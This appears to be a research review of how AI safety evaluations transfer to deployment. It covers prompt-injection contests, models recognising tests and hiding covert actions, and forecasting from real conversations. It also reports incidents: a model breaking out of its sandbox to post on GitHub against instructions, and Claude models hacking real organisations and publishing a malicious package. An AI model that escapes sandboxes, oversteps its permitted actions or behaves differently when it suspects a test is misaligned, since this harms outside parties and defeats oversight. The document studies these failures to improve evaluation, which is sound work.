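Contests to break language models are closer to real attacks, because contestants write text much as a real attacker would. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April of that year. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents were built on 22 models and worked in 44 simulated jobs. More than 60,000 of the attempts succeeded.

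The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attack per forbidden behaviour, the models misbehaved in 20 to 60 percent of cases. With ten attacks per behaviour, the figure approached 100 percent for most models. The attacks also worked well on the two new models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured in more detail how the source of an attack affects its transfer. In the researchers' contest, 464 people hid instructions in emails, web pages and code that an agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models from the contest and two others. The attacks worked 53 percent of the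 time on Qwen3 VL, 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5. On Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, they worked 16 percent of the time.

Attacks found on robust models transferred much better than attacks found on weak ones. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. None of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a robust model with attacks collected from weaker models will therefore learn little from a good result.

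Some of this transfer may have occurred because contestants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another. They also saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker usually would not. Still, some attacks needed almost no adapting. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's task as a simulation worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

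Many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had originally broken, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Because an attack may work only some of the time, one failed attempt after a fix is poor evidence that the fix worked.

Both contests used simulated tools and accounts, so they measured how well attacks transfer from one model to another but not how many would work on a finished product with all its safeguards.

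### Models that recognise a test

Unlike cars, language models can often tell a test from real use, and they may behave differently when they do. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation. For each of several standard evaluations, the model labelled at least 98.9 percent of the records as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. It seems to have recognised most of the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

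A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In 1.2 percent of samples from one group of alignment tests and 26.8 percent from another, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment. In real use, the rate was 0.018 percent.

A model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. On 26 tests not used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that recognising a test made covert actions less likely. They could not rule out that this caused part of the improvement, and that part might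 disappear in deployment.

Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the misalignment rate rose to about 8 percent when researchers partly suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted by Ivanov, Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of that model, but the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo drew little evidence from the result.

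In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI looked for the origin of "metagaming", their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story the model has been given. They studied a stretch of o3's training that rewarded the model for solving hard problems and included no safety training. Over that stretch, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

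The changes between this early version and the o3 that OpenAI released varied by test. In a test that pushes the model to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent and metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In a test that gives the model a reason to do badly on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misbehaviour from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Recognising oversight therefore does not always make a model behave better, and developers cannot correct a test score by assuming that it does.

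Test recognition is only one reason good test results may not carry over to deployment. In the 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the change from chat to agentic tasks is enough to explain why misbehaviour survived safety training, even without test recognition.

### Forecasts from real conversations

Building tests from real use can make them less recognisable as tests. Companies already collect data on their products, but *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that figures such as clicks and retention do not show whether the alignment claims that developers base on benchmarks are true. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made forecasts they could check.

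Researchers took conversations between users and an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tools. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model was released, they applied the same graders to its real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had changed the method slightly after the model's release.

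The researchers compared this method with an existing OpenAI evaluation made of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. That evaluation is a collection of reproducible test cases, so the comparison bears directly on the four-premise argument. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the existing evaluation correctly predicted the direction of the change 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while the simulated conversations did so 92 percent of the time.

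The comparison covers a few dozen forecasts at most, but it suggests that a model's score on prompts that an earlier model failed is a poor predictor of how often it will misbehave in use. Those prompts are an unusual sample, and a new model can do better on them while doing worse on others.

Simulated conversations also gave useful estimates of how common each kind of misbehaviour would be. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption was often nearly right because many rates had barely changed. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than that assumption on eight.

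The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real product. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the product, changes in what users asked would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

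Such differences matter more for agents, whose behaviour depends on files, websites and tools. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, the right version of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, up from 11.6 percent without these aids. The simulations were realistic enough that the judge could no longer tell them from real sessions, but the researchers did not check forecasts for agents against later behaviour, as they had for ChatGPT.

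Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. When the test was repeated with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

The method can forecast a model's behavior in ordinary use much better than its behavior under attack. Like any test on a random sample, it will usually miss very rare failures, and it cannot include an input that nobody sent to the old model. The ChatGPT study also left out business customers, developers who connect their own software, and conversations with attached files, where an outsider may be able to plant hostile text.

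### Tests built from failures in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also reports that fixing recorded failures made a deployed model safer. The model was built to work alone for very long periods, and when employees began using it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. In one case, it was instructed to post its results only on Slack, but a benchmark's rules called for posting them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub.

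OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the recorded failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It found that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in deployment, but gave no rates from before and after. It also made several changes at once, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from training on the recorded failures and how much from the new monitor. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. In the several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. However, employees were using the model normally during that time, so this is weak evidence of how the system would behave if an outsider tried to make it fail.

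### When models treated the real internet as a simulation

The most thoroughly studied failures of 2026 happened during tests but affected real systems. In July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth incident. In each case, the model had to find a secret piece of text on a simulated computer. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

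In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those machines to enter a security company's database.

Mythos 5 caused harm while repeatedly stating that the real internet was a simulation, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave well because it suspects a test. Anthropic first took Mythos 5's statements largely at face value, but later concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing its task. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised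 such evidence after only about 1 percent of its actions.

Earlier tests had shown milder versions of the same behaviour. Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation, and Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' credentials. But Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal anything this severe. None of its earlier cybersecurity tests had combined conflicting signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

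The tests also failed to show the importance of a training decision. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits. The version without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version easier to use, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers this a mistake that probably made the model behave worse.

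Anthropic then tried to reproduce the incidents, first by rerunning models from points in the original records. Just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, researchers added signs that the network was real. The model then acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, but it continued about as often as before. It always abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 percent of reruns.

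Good behaviour in a recorded case can be as hard to reproduce as bad behaviour. Another model, used only for internal research, had stopped its attack after it identified its target as real. When researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5 percent of the time. The original record alone would have made the model seem much safer than it was.

Anthropic also built new simulations that resembled the incidents. One gave the model a hacking task it could not complete within the rules. Another gave it ordinary coding work it could not finish without breaking out of its sandbox. The table shows how often three models misbehaved.

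| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The behaviour is therefore reproducible, and newer models show less of it. The rates are a poor forecast of real harm, though, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users create similar conditions. In addition, the two newer models took severely harmful actions only after their output described their surroundings as fake, which was correct in these simulations. Whether they would do the same on the real internet depends on how well they distinguish it from a simulation, and a simulation can measure that only indirectly.

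A separate incident makes it less likely that the faulty test environment was the only cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's own cybersecurity tests, where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In all these tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that protect the released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

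### Where transfer is established and where it is unmeasured

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets three conditions for using a test to infer how a system will behave in deployment. The test must be large enough to detect the differences that matter, its inputs must represent those in deployment, and passing it must reflect a general property rather than familiarity with the test. The evidence varies mainly in how well it meets the second and third conditions.

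The evidence for transfer is strongest for fairly common misbehaviour in ordinary chat, where developers can draw a large, representative sample from recent use. It is also strong for attacks that move from a robust language model to a weaker one, because the same pattern appeared in two large contests. In both cases, researchers measured the outcome on the target itself instead of assuming it would resemble the test.

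Transfer often fails when the surrounding system changes, as it did with the cars and with ChatGPT's browser. Transfer also fails from weak models to robust ones, and sometimes from chat to agentic work. A low rate of misbehaviour in an alignment test is hard to interpret if the model recognised that it was being tested.

Nobody appears to have measured whether repairing a test case built from deliberately chosen far OOD inputs also makes a deployed system more robust to such inputs. Representative samples and fixed benchmarks, such as MOOD by Feng and colleagues, do not include an attacker who searches for failures. Contests do include attackers, but neither of the two described above had developers repair the failures and then let people attack the repaired product.

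In a direct test of transfer, a developer would record a set of failures, repair them, and forecast how often attacks on the released product would succeed. Independent attackers who knew about the repair would then try to break the product with any input they liked, and the developer would publish both the forecast and the result. The test would still measure only what those attackers found in the time they had.
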